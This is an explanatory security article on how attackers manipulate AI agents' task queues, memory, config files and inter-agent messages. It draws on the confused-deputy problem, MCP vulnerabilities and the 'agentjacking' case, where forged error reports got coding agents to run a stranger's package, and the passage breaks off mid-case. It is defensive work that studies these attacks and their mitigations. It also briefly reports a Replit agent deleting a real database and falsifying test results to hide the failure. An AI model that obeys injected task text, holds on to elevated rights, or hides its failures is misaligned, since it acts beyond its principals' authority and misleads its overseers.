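# Task-queue manipulation of AI agents: privileged actions obtained under the guise of routine work

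## How a queued task becomes a privileged action

An AI agent is a language model running in a program that lets it plan steps and use tools. Companies give agents a growing share of routine technical work, such as restarting servers, sorting support tickets, installing updates and cleaning up databases. Such an agent usually takes tasks from a queue, carries them out unsupervised, and logs in with its own account rather than the requester's. In task-queue manipulation, a person exploits this setup to make the agent do something they have no right to do themselves, such as read a payroll table or create an administrator account. They do this by adding a task to the queue, changing one already there, or disguising the request as maintenance.

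The agent logs in to the payroll database with a valid key and real permissions, so the attack works even if the database has no flaws. The weakness is in the earlier steps, which turn one person's words into an action taken under someone else's authority. Those steps are easiest to see in a job where nothing goes wrong.

### A server restart, step by step

An employee finds that the company's reports server has stopped responding and files a ticket asking for a restart. The ticket system numbers the request, records the sender and adds it to the list of open tickets. For security purposes, that list is a task queue, an ordered store of work that an agent will act on, whether engineers designed it as a queue or people merely use it as one.

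The agent's program then fetches the ticket. The program is separate from the model, though most people call both "the agent". The model takes in text and produces text. The program assembles the model's input, which includes standing instructions from the developers, descriptions of the available tools, the ticket, and perhaps notes saved from earlier jobs. It then acts on the model's output. Here the output is a short plan: check whether the server responds, look at its log, restart it, check again, and close the ticket.

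Many agents keep updating their plans as they work. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes this pattern, which developers call ReAct, for "reason and act". Anything such an agent reads during the job, including the server's log, can therefore change what it does next.

To restart the reports server, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function with particular arguments. Here the call contains the name of a restart function and the name of the server. The model cannot run the function itself. The program runs it, and the function connects to the server with a key that belongs to a service account. The server checks that the key's holder may restart services, and then restarts without checking anything about the employee who wrote the ticket. OWASP groups service accounts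 with agents' API keys as "non-human identities" and warns that they may lack the session-based oversight of an ordinary user login.

The agent is designed to act with its service account's permissions rather than the employee's, because its job is to do things that employees cannot do themselves. The company has decided that staff may have this server restarted on request, but not that they may have its firewall switched off. If the same service account can do both, switching off the firewall is a privileged action, meaning one that the agent's credentials allow but the person behind the request may not take. Only company policy separates the two actions, and the server does not enforce that policy.

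Service accounts often have more access than their owners intended. OWASP's guide describes agents with overly broad access to APIs, and agents that inherit excessive permissions from a user's session or a service token. Even where every tool enforces its own limits, an agent can fetch sensitive data with one tool and put it into a reply that the user sees, so reviewing permissions one by one will not reveal everything a stranger could obtain from the agent.

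### Orders and documents in one stream of text

Before the model produces any output, the program joins the developers' instructions, the ticket and the log into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. David C bases an argument on this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a visitor types commands in the database language SQL into a form field, and the site's database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never interpret that text as an instruction, whatever it contains. A language model can't separate instructions from other text this way because inside the model, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model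 predicts a likely continuation of all the text so far, including both instructions and documents.

The post's example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model treats that line as an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no direct access to the system writes text that the system later processes, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. In the restart agent's case, the attacker's text is in the log.

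Developers can partly defend against prompt injection by trying to detect injected instructions, training models to prioritize the developers' instructions, or marking which passages are data. David C regards all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The "may" is justified, because the argument rests on how current models work and gives no figure for how often a well-trained model fails. The argument also covers only the model, and the program around it can still refuse a tool call. David C recommends that designers rely more on such safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

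One rule in the post, which comes from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is sensible for an agent that reads email from strangers, but awkward for the restart agent if applied strictly. The employee cannot restart servers, so the agent could not restart them either while handling the employee's ticket, and it could do nothing its users cannot already do. Such an agent seems to need more precise rules about what each person may ask for.

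### The confused deputy

Engineers met the underlying problem decades before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was kept in a system directory, and staff gave it permission to write files there so that it could save the usage statistics it collected. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned that file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

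Hardy then considered and rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in the system directory, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and the list would need changing every time someone added one. Hardy concluded that the code, though correct when the programmers wrote it, became wrong when the staff granted the licence.

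Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the licence, and had no way to keep them apart. This made it a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, not just its name.

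The restart agent is in the same position as the compiler. It gets some authority from the ticket's sender, who is allowed to request a restart, and much more from its service account. OWASP's guide describes a closely related case in which an agent is allowed to run database queries but does not properly check the user's input and credentials. An attacker can then get the agent to run high-privilege queries that the attacker could not run directly.

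The agent's case is worse than that of Hardy's compiler, which was confusable because of a design gap that engineers could close. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". A developer could imitate Tymshare's repair by having the model identify whose authority it is using before each tool call, but text that misleads the model about its task can also lead it to identify the wrong authority, so something outside the model has to keep the two authorities separate.

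Hardy's remark about when the code became wrong is useful for judging agents. An agent that reads tickets and drafts replies may be harmless for a year, then become dangerous when someone adds an administrator key, even though its model and instructions haven't changed. A review that covers only the model and its prompt will miss this danger.

### The maintenance window

OWASP also maintains the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a method for rating how severe a weakness in an agent is. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). One of the AIVSS example attacks, a two-sentence scenario titled "Exploiting a Maintenance Window", describes an agent that holds elevated permissions for a limited time because it is doing system maintenance. An attacker identifies the agent and extends these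 permissions by manipulating its task queue. The attacker then uses the agent to reach restricted systems or to install backdoors, hidden ways of getting back in, "under the guise of maintenance".

Temporary rights are normally good practice because they follow the principle of least privilege, which gives an agent only the permissions its present task needs, for only as long as it needs them. In this scenario, the attacker extends that time limit. If the rights end when the work is done, anyone who can add work can extend them. OWASP does not explain how the extension happens, so this is only one reading, and the altered task may instead request a longer window. A fixed expiry time that no queue entry can change would block both methods. The maintenance cover also makes the attacker's actions look routine, because colleagues expect restarts, configuration changes and unusual logins during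 maintenance.

The maintenance-window scenario includes no named product or victim, though some other entries in the same list refer to vulnerabilities that researchers found in real products, such as the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The scenario is best read as a coherent path that an attacker could take, and it doesn't show how often anyone has taken it.

OWASP places the scenario under "Agent Access Control Violation", the second of ten risks that it orders by expert-assessed severity. The same entry lists the separate weaknesses from which such an attack could draw:

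- Temporal Permission Drift, where an agent's permissions persist after the task that justified them.
- Control-Flow Hijacking, where attackers alter the task plans and action histories that steer a system of several agents.
- Multi-Agent Permission Mismatch, a confused deputy made of two agents, where one without access to some data asks a more privileged one to fetch it.

In another of the entry's scenarios, an agent keeps an administrator role for thirty minutes after finishing a task, and an attacker gives it commands during that time. Because nobody revoked the role on time, the attacker does not need to tamper with a queue to extend the agent's access.

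### Where the scenario comes from and where the lists put it

The category behind the scenario predates AIVSS. Precize's *Top 10 threats and mitigation for AI Agents* (November 2024), a community project on GitHub whose editors included Vishwas Manral and Ken Huang, lists "Agent Authorization and Control Hijacking" first, as AAI001. The same category comes first in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (28 May 2025), a manual for people who test agents by attacking them. Huang was the guide's lead author, and it credits Manral's earlier research.

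The guide comes close to describing the maintenance window. Huang (2025) tells testers to look for times when an agent temporarily needs elevated permissions and then try to "extend or exploit this window". Testers should also check that the agent gives up the permissions when the task ends and cannot carry them into the next. No document states that the AIVSS scenario descends from AAI001, but the shared vocabulary and Huang's part in the Precize list, the guide and the AIVSS announcement make it likely.

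OWASP's other lists spread the same attack over several headings. Its threat guide lists seventeen threats, and the closest match is T3, Privilege Compromise. In one example, an attacker gets an agent to invoke temporary administrator rights on the pretext of troubleshooting, then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. T2, Tool Misuse, covers harm that an agent does within its granted permissions, and T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, covers attacks that redirect the agent's goals.

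In December 2025 OWASP (2025) also released a shorter Top 10 for Agentic Applications. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* summarises the list's third entry, Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), as the exploitation of trust and delegation through role inheritance, control flows and the agent's context. The maintenance window fits that entry best, though Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) also applies where the altered queue changes the agent's goal. None of these lists has a category for the queue itself, so a team that works through them heading by heading could cover permissions, tools and goals without checking who can write to the queue.

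### Three points of failure

The labels matter less to a defender than the place where the process breaks, and there are three such places.

An attacker can add a task or alter one. Suppose someone gains write access to the ticket database and changes the server name in an approved restart request. The agent reads the task correctly, plans sensibly and restarts the wrong server. The fault lies in whatever allowed the edit, since even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would act on what appears to be an ordinary task in its usual place.

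In other cases the queue is intact, but the agent mistakes a piece of text for a task. An honest employee files a ticket asking why a server stopped, and the agent opens the log to find out. A line in the log reads like an instruction, and the agent follows it. This is indirect prompt injection, and tighter control over who may file tickets does not prevent it.

A genuine task can also grow beyond the original request. The employee may ask for a restart that needs elevated rights, but the agent may then also change a configuration, move on to a second server, or keep the rights after the ticket has closed. A check on the sender's identity passes because the sender was entitled to make the original request, but the task had no limit on its scope or duration. The maintenance-window scenario combines this failure with queue tampering, as the attacker alters the list of work and thereby extends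 the agent's temporary rights.

The same malicious ticket can be either an added task or a text that the agent mistakes for a task, depending on what the program told the model to do with tickets. Suppose an agent works on a ticket list open to the public. If its job is to carry out the tickets, a malicious ticket is an added task. If its job is only to sort them by urgency, the tickets are material to be sorted, and an agent that obeys one has mistaken a text for a task. Anyone assessing such an agent should establish early which job it has, because a surprising number of systems use vague instructions such as "handle incoming tickets", which could mean either.

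All three failures require an attacker, but agents also do damage without one, when they misread a request or pursue a goal by a route that nobody would have approved. OWASP's guide covers part of this under T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, which its summary table describes as arising "without direct malicious input". The guide applies this distinction inconsistently. Its longer description of T7 includes attackers, and it lists one of the best-known accidents under supply chain attacks, although its account mentions no attacker. In that accident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP attributes the loss to poor separation between test and production systems, tools that ran without isolation, and unvalidated prompts.

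An accident and an attack can look the same from the logs alone, because both can involve a valid key being used to call a permitted function that deletes a table. Narrow permissions limit the damage from both. Checking who issued a task helps only against an attack, since a mistaken agent is usually working on a task that someone properly gave it. If an agent has handled ten thousand ordinary tickets without an accident, that is some evidence that it will handle the next ordinary ticket safely, but very little evidence that it will safely handle a ticket written to make it fail, because an attacker can look for the rare wording that works and then reuse it.

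## Listing every way work can reach an agent

An intake route is a path by which text or a record becomes work for an agent. Agents usually have more of these routes than their owners remember, so a defender's first job is to list them. The restart agent's obvious route is the ticket form, but its ticket database may also accept entries from an email gateway, another program and an administrator's console. Each of these is a separate route, with its own set of people or programs that can submit entries.

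Design documents show only the routes that somebody planned, so it is safer to work backwards from the running program. The defender looks for everything that can start a job, everything the program adds to the model's input, and every network port on which the program listens, then traces each one to the people and machines that can change it. The inventory answers four questions about each route:

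- Who can write to it, including anyone who can edit an existing entry?
- What checks the writer's identity, and does it do so on every request?
- What is the most powerful thing the agent may do in response?
- Does a person see the task before the agent acts on it?

Researchers often sort an agent's inputs by type instead. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) assigns each type a trust level and notes that people generally consider the developers' instructions and the user's prompt trustworthy. This can mislead the owner of a ticket agent, because the program may pass a stranger's ticket to the model as the user's prompt. The inventory should record who could have written the text, regardless of where the program places it in the model's input.

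### Queues that did not check ownership

AgentGPT is an open-source tool for running agents from a web browser. Each job is a "run" with a list of tasks attached. VulnCheck's *AgentGPT 1.0.0 Authorization Bypass via Agent Task Creation* describes a flaw (CVE-2026-65699) that let any logged-in user attach tasks to another user's run. The server looked up the run by the identifier in the request but didn't check that the run belonged to the user making the request. An attacker with a valid identifier could corrupt the run's task history, use up its allowance of steps and increase its owner's bill for the model.

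VulnCheck lists no fix, and the developers had archived AgentGPT on 28 January 2026, six months before the flaw became public. Anyone still running it would have to add the ownership check themselves or retire the tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65699* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of only 2.3 out of 10 on the current scale and 4.2 on an older one. The low score fits the listed consequences, which do not include privileged actions. The same missing check would be far more serious if the agent held an administrator key.

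A similar flaw affected AgenticMail, which gives agents their own email addresses and phone numbers. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-57494* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, versions before 0.9.64 let an agent with few privileges list the tasks waiting for another agent, then claim them, complete them or mark them as failed. AgenticMail used task identifiers as capabilities, the kind of reference that Hardy preferred, so whoever held one could act on the task. This works only if unauthorized agents cannot get the identifiers, but the listing function gave them to any agent that called it.

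The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data sources, has had the same problem. Some versions of its Python software kit included an experimental feature for long-running tasks. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-52870* explains that on a server with this feature switched on, any connected client could list, read and cancel other clients' tasks. The server stored each task under its identifier alone and did not check whether the client making a request had created the task. Version 1.27.2 ties each task to the session that created it and reports the task as nonexistent to any other session.

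That was a fault in one implementation, but the standard itself has a related gap. Under MCP's Tasks extension, a server can respond to a slow request with a task identifier, which the client later uses to fetch the result, answer questions that come up during the task, or cancel it. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, requires identifiers that outsiders cannot guess but does not require the server to check who is presenting one.

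*Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, traces how this happened. The proposal behind the extension had four security points. The published specification keeps three of them word for word but omits the one that required servers to authenticate and authorize every task request. Mindgard thinks the omission was an accident and has raised it with the maintainers. The project's conformance tests fit that explanation, because they still list the missing requirement, marked as one that testers cannot observe from the messages a server sends.

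A server can therefore pass every conformance test without checking who owns a task, so a vendor's claim to follow the standard does not settle the inventory's question about identity. The Model Context Protocol developers acknowledge in the proposal that some servers cannot tie a task to a user, which leaves the task identifier as "the only line of defense". Mindgard points out that these identifiers tend to end up in logs, support tickets and pasted error messages. It advises developers to check every task request against the logged-in user, return the same error for another user's task as for a nonexistent one, and let no task outlive the credential that created it.

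### The shared-queue scenario

The security guide for MCP's November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) describes an attack in which the queue delivers the malicious work. In the scenario, an operator runs several copies of a server, which pass events to one another through a shared queue. Each event carries a session ID, a string that identifies one client's connection. An attacker obtains someone else's session ID and sends a malicious event to one copy of the server, which puts it in the queue. Another copy collects the event and delivers it to the victim's client, which acts on it as if it were a genuine response.

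The server doesn't check who the sender is, because it accepts the session ID as proof of identity. The guide tells developers to verify every incoming request, never to use sessions for authentication, and to generate session IDs at random. It also recommends storing queue entries under both the user's ID and the session ID, and taking the user's ID from the verified login rather than from anything the client sends. An attacker with only a stolen session ID then can't put an event in another user's part of the queue.

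The guide names no victim, but a related flaw appeared in published software. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the MCP Python SDK before version 1.27.2 answered requests within a session without checking which authenticated user had sent them.

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between requests now issues a handle, such as a workflow ID, and the client sends it back each time. The Model Context Protocol security guide now warns of "state handle hijacking", in which someone obtains or guesses another user's handle and the server does not check whose it is. The remedy is much the same. The server stores the data under a user ID from the verified login and rejects the handle if anyone else presents it. Defenders should still find out which version each server uses, because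 the shared-queue scenario applies to servers that kept sessions.

### Control interfaces on the agent's own machine

Some agents take their tasks from a server on the developer's computer. Programmers often leave such servers unprotected because they expect only programs on that computer to connect. Two disclosures in 2026 showed that web pages could also connect.

Cline, an open-source coding assistant, has a Kanban board where developers create tasks and assign them to the agent. Layani (2026), in *Hijacking the Agent*, reported that any website a developer visited while version 0.1.59 of the board was running could connect to it. The site could read the developer's tasks and conversations, type into the agent's terminal and stop running jobs. The board did not ask for credentials or check the origin, the part of a connection request in which the browser reports which site it came from.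 Browsers block scripts from reading other sites' responses to ordinary requests, but the board used WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections, and browsers leave the server to decide which sites can open them.

The board was unsafe on all four inventory questions. Any website the developer opened could write to it, and nothing checked the site's identity. The agent had the developer's full rights on the machine, and a "bypass permissions" setting, on by default, let it run commands without approval. Layani, of the security company Oasis Security, adds that the server kept no record of where connections came from, so an investigator could not later tell the attacker's input from the developer's.

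Layani recommended checking the origin and requiring a token, a secret that the genuine board would send with each connection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* quotes Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd as saying that version 0.1.66 fixes the flaw. But OSV's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-44211* (2026), published on 1 June, lists no public patch and gives the affected versions as 2.13.0 and earlier, which does not match the board's own numbering. Teams that use the board should check the version of the Kanban package itself and turn off the bypass setting whichever version they have.

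In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) disclosed a similar weakness in AutoGen Studio, a prototype interface for building groups of agents, and named it AutoJack. AutoGen Studio did check the origin, but it accepted anything from the local machine. Microsoft found that if an agent on that machine browsed the web, scripts on the pages it opened counted as local and passed the check.

Two further checks were missing. The login system skipped MCP connections because the MCP code was expected to check them itself. It did not, so turning on authentication in the settings left them unprotected. The interface also had no list of permitted programs, so it would start any program specified in a connection. A malicious page could therefore run commands under the developer's account as soon as the agent opened it. The browser ran the page's script without involving the model, so the attack would have worked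 even if the model had ignored every instruction on the page.

The maintainers changed the interface so that the server stores the start-up details itself and refuses connections it does not recognise, and they put MCP connections behind the normal login check. Microsoft does not mention a list of permitted programs among the fixes, although it advises other developers to keep one. The exposure was small because it was limited to developers who built the software from its source code during a limited period. Microsoft writes at one point that the login gap was in the released package, but a search of all 55 Python files in the current release found no trace of the MCP interface.

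The inventory needs a separate row for each local service that the agent's machine can reach. Microsoft recommends requiring authentication even on these services and running a browsing agent under a separate user account or in a separate container or virtual machine.

### Stored plans and memory

An agent that works on a job for several days saves its plan and notes and later reads them back as its own, so anyone who can change the saved text can change the job. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) tested this on agents that operate websites. Browser-use, which has no separate planning stage, was vulnerable even to crude insertions in its memory. Agent-E, whose planner compares each step with the user's request, usually rejected unrelated steps but was still vulnerable when the inserted steps looked like a plausible part of the task. Defences that stopped ordinary prompt injection did not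 stop these attacks.

Restricting access to the stored files is necessary, but the agent also writes to its own memory and may do so on a stranger's behalf. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) attributes this partly to the model's inability to separate instructions from other text, which lets a web page trigger a command to save something. The model also cannot reliably tell which of several sources supplied a given statement, so the program has to record provenance (where the data came from and who could have changed it) when saving. Without that record, the inventory should count everyone whose text the agent reads as a possible writer to its memory.

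### Schedules and background runs

Always-on agents also start work without a request. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, has a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at intervals to check email, news feeds and unfinished tasks. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to the material the agent reads during these checks. By default, a heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation, and the model processes it much like a user message. The chat window does not show the heartbeat's prompt or tool calls. If the agent finds nothing that needs attention, the system also suppresses its reply, so the user may never learn that the heartbeat ran.

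Zhang and colleagues built a closed copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and placed misleading posts where OpenClaw agents would read them in the background. They then gave the agents tasks in software security, finance and academic referencing. False information influenced up to 61% of the agents' responses in the same session, and apparent agreement among other posters was the strongest factor. Through routine note-saving, the agents saved the falsehoods to long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and influence on later sessions was up to 76%. The misleading posts still affected later sessions when they were mixed with ordinary ones.

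These percentages are the highest the researchers observed, and they apply to the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February removes uneventful heartbeats from the session's transcript, though Zhang and colleagues argue that the risk remains as long as background and foreground work share a session. The posts contained false claims rather than hidden commands, so filters that look for injected instructions would have had little to detect. In the paper's opening example, an agent reads an email that its user never opens. The email recommends a particular software version, and the agent installs that version days later when the user asks for a deployment.

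Both the schedule and the material that scheduled jobs read need protection. OpenClaw keeps its list of background tasks in a file that the agent can edit, so the agent counts as one of the file's writers. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) found a related weakness in QClaw, a variant that does not protect its start-up process against tampering. An attacker who had already gained some privileges could add a scheduled job that restores their access after a restart, even if the defenders had closed the original way in. Regularly comparing the job list with an approved copy stored elsewhere would reveal such additions.

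### Configuration files

Configuration files are intake routes if they contain instructions that the program adds to the model's input or commands that the computer runs directly. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claw agents load seven instruction files at the start of a session and can edit them while working. These files cover matters such as the agent's behaviour, tools and owner.

*Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studies configuration files that run commands. Software projects use them to build programs or start tools, often in the background, without showing the user what is running. Once a setup works, developers rarely open these files again. In a user study, more than half the participants delegated configuration work to agents, which may follow instructions from a web page while doing it. The researchers got malicious content into configuration files in all nine combinations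 of agent and code editor tested, and their prototype could run arbitrary commands in every agent except Cursor.

The delay between the edit and its effect makes this route easy to miss. A developer watching the agent sees it change a settings file, as requested. The harmful command runs later, when somebody builds the project. If colleagues share the file, the command may run on their machines too. The inventory should therefore list who can change each file, including the agent, and everything the file causes to run.

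### Messages from other agents

Many systems divide work between a planner, which breaks a job into steps, and executors, which carry them out. An executor treats the planner's message as its task. *PEAR* (2025), a test suite for such systems, measured how often attacks made the agents do what the attacker wanted. Altering messages between planner and executor succeeded more than 60% of the time in most settings, and more than 77% of the time for harmful tasks on Google's Gemini models. Altering an agent's standing instructions succeeded more than 60% of the time in every setting. Taking over only an executor usually did less damage, because an executor controls its own steps but not the overall plan.

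The researchers gave themselves access to the messages, so the figures measure how much harm follows once attackers have that access, not how often they get it. The models tested are also more than a year old now. The figures are still a good reason to give messages between agents their own row in the inventory, even when both agents belong to the same company.

If one agent passes work to another, anyone who can influence the sending agent can potentially write to the receiving agent's queue. Checking the sending agent's identity does not reveal who made the original request, unless that person's identity is attached to the task in a form that neither agent can alter.

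### An invented inventory

In an invented example, a company with 2,000 employees runs an IT-operations agent that has several service accounts with different permissions. The program chooses an account based on the route each task took to reach the agent. The company's security team finds six routes.

| Intake route | Possible writers | Identity check | Highest privilege reached | Does a person see it first? |
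|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public support mailbox | Anyone with an email address | None | Read server status | No |
| Messages from the recruitment agent | Anyone who applies for a job | Covers the agent, not the applicant | Create staff accounts | No |
| Monitoring alerts | 2,600 devices on the office network | None | Restart services | No |
| Staff ticket form | 2,000 employees | Company login | Restart services | No |
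| Maintenance instructions in a shared code repository | 140 developers | Company login | Administrator on all servers | No |
| Nightly job list | 4 operations engineers | Company login | Administrator on all servers | Yes, a second engineer |

For each route, the team needs to compare what each writer may do alone with what the agent will do for them, then count the people for whom the two differ. Ranking routes by number of writers would put the mailbox near the top, even though it reaches very little. The nightly job list would be near the top if routes were ranked by privilege, but its four writers already administer the servers and gain nothing from asking the agent.

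On that basis, the recruitment agent's messages come first. The team originally wrote "one agent" in the column for writers, but then somebody asked whose text that agent reads. It reads job applications, so applicants can influence an agent that requests staff accounts, even though they have no rights in the company's systems. The team removes account creation from this route and has an IT employee create the accounts, which adds a few minutes for each new hire.

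The maintenance instructions come next. Of the 140 developers who can edit them, only the four operations engineers have administrator rights, so the other 136 could gain those rights by editing a file. The instructions change only a few times a month, so the team can require one of the four engineers to approve every edit without much delay.

Monitoring alerts rank third, because an unauthorised restart is disruptive but usually recoverable. If the agent accepts alerts only from the authenticated monitoring server, the number of devices that can send it alerts directly falls from 2,600 to one. Those alerts could still be unsafe to obey, because they may quote text that an outsider wrote.

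The ticket form can stay open as long as its service account can restart only the servers that the company has approved for staff requests. The mailbox can also stay open once the team has checked that the agent's replies do not give strangers useful details about the servers.

This order depends on the separate service accounts. If the agent used one administrator account for everything, every row of the table would read "administrator on all servers", and the public mailbox would become the most urgent problem. Splitting the account may then be a better first step than closing any single route.

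## Cases in which reports, tickets and messages became commands

AgentGPT and AgenticMail had flaws that let people write to queues they should not have been able to reach. Companies leave other queues open on purpose so that visitors' browsers can report errors, users can report bugs and customers can send email. A company can't know in advance what these submissions will contain. In the cases below, the queue accepted submissions as intended, and the harm came from an agent acting on their content.

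### Agentjacking through error reports

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. When a page crashes in a visitor's browser, a script on the page sends Sentry a report using a key called a Data Source Name (DSN). Anyone can find the key in the page's source code. Sentry says in its documentation that the key is safe to publish, because its holder can submit reports but not read them. As long as only people read the reports, a stranger could do little with the key except send junk or try to mislead an engineer.

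Many developers now connect a coding agent to Sentry through Sentry's MCP server and ask it to fix open errors. Tenet Security, in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), showed how a stranger could exploit this, and called the attack "agentjacking". The researchers used a public key to submit a false error report. They formatted the text so that, when the MCP server passed it to an agent, it looked like Sentry's own advice to resolve the error by running a diagnostic program.

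When a developer asked the agent to look into unresolved errors, the agent downloaded the program from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and ran it under the developer's account. The program belonged to Tenet, which used it to confirm that the attack had worked. A criminal's version could have taken cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private code repositories.

Sentry's MCP server only retrieves text. The agent could run the program because the developer had separately given it access to the command line. A reviewer who looked at either connection alone might reasonably approve it, since reading error reports is harmless and a coding agent needs to run commands. Nothing between the two connections checked whether the developer had allowed a command that first appeared in a stranger's error report.

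The researchers also told agents in their standing instructions to distrust whatever their tools returned, but the agents still ran the program. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that an agent investigating a problem treats the fix as its own conclusion, so it never applies the warning about outside data. His interpretation is plausible, but a test would have to distinguish it from simpler explanations, such as that the agents gave the warning less weight than a convincing error report.

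### What Tenet's figures count

News reports repeated three figures from the research, often as if they described the same thing.

The largest figure, 2,388, is the number of organisations whose Sentry keys the researchers found and judged usable for sending false reports. According to Hyrax's *Agentjacking is operational* (2026), they found the keys passively, for example by searching public code and an index of internet-connected systems. Only 71 of the organisations, about 3%, had sites among the million most popular on the web. The attack also requires that someone at the organisation has connected an agent to Sentry and let it run commands, which a public key does not reveal. The figure therefore estimates how many organisations a stranger could send a false report to, and the number open to takeover is presumably smaller.

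The second figure is "100+", and accounts differ on what it counts. Tenet Security writes that more than 100 agents acted on the false errors. The Hacker News (2026) reports tests against more than 100 organisations, while Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the code. At the reported 85% success rate, tests at 100 organisations would have succeeded at about 85, while success at 100 would have required tests at about 118. Tenet's own wording is the safest to use. One large company may run dozens of agents, so 100 agents could belong to far fewer than 100 companies.

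The Hacker News describes the 85% as a success rate "against injected errors", which does not make clear whether an error that no agent opened counts as a failure. If such errors are excluded, the figure measures how often agents obeyed a report they had read, and an attacker's overall success rate would be lower because some reports would go unread. Pinggy's *Agentjacking* (2026) goes further than the evidence when it presents the figure as an 85% chance that the reader's own agent would run an attacker's code.

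The tests reached working systems at real companies. Hyrax lists a Fortune 500 enterprise whose parent was worth around $250 billion, a large hosting provider, a scientific computing firm and several start-ups. The agents included Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, and one Codex agent ran in a sandbox inside an automated build system. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* adds that the testers took over all the coding agents at the $250 billion company with one false report. The other accounts support only the claim that an agent there ran the test code.

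Tenet also argues that existing security products cannot detect the attack, because every step uses authorised access. That explains why a firewall or a login system would miss it. But a program that asked the developer before running unfamiliar software would have interrupted the attack, and keeping real keys out of the agent's environment would have limited the damage. Tenet has a commercial interest in its conclusion that only protection at the agent's runtime remains. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's launch on 17 June, eight days after the research appeared.

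### Sentry's refusal of a root-cause fix

On 3 June the researchers told Sentry about the attack. Sentry acknowledged the problem the same day but declined to fix its root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It then added a filter that blocks one string, which Hackread identifies as the text used in Tenet's demonstration. An attacker who worded the report differently would presumably get past it. The press got Sentry's words from Tenet, so Sentry's full reasoning may be better than the short quotation suggests.

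Vaughan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, understands Sentry's objection as applying to the point where reports come in, with the root cause left to model vendors and agent developers. On that narrower claim Sentry has a good case. Nutrient's *Emerging threats*, written by a document-software company that received a forged report of this kind, explains why the obvious repairs fail:

- Sentry could require a signature on each report, but the visitor's browser would need the signing key, and anyone could copy it from there.
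- It could accept reports only from a customer's own website, but an attacker's script can send reports without using a browser at all, and many services have to accept reports from a wide range of devices.

Filtering by content is no easier, because a genuine error message can contain almost anything, including commands and instructions from the software that failed. A strict filter would discard reports that engineers need.

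But Sentry also supplies the MCP server that hands reports to agents, and these objections don't apply there. The server could strip out the formatting that lets a stranger's text imitate Sentry's own advice, and return that text in separate fields marked as coming from outside. Tenet's failed warnings suggest that a label alone would not stop an agent from obeying a plain sentence in one of those fields. But a program around the model could use the label, for instance to refuse to run commands that came from those fields. Sentry seems right that it can't solve the problem alone, but it could make the attack harder.

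Sternberg does not think any one vendor can solve the problem. Anthropic cannot know enough about each customer's business to tell a normal installation from a malicious one, and Sentry cannot see what an agent does with a report once the report leaves Sentry's servers. Sternberg compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had settled who was responsible for what.

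Until someone settles it for agents, the job falls to whoever connects the two products. That team's usual tools may not flag the problem, because according to Forkast it has no CVE, the public identifier that vulnerability scanners look for. Tenet has released free protective settings called Agent-JackStop, but they cover only Cursor and Claude Code, and Forkast notes that they limit the damage from prompt injection without eliminating it.

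### A forged alert at Nutrient

On 3 June, the day Tenet contacted Sentry, unfamiliar alerts began to appear in Nutrient's error monitoring. They stated that the problem needed no code change and recommended running a diagnostic program. The program's name on npm differed by one letter from the name Sentry uses to publish its real packages.

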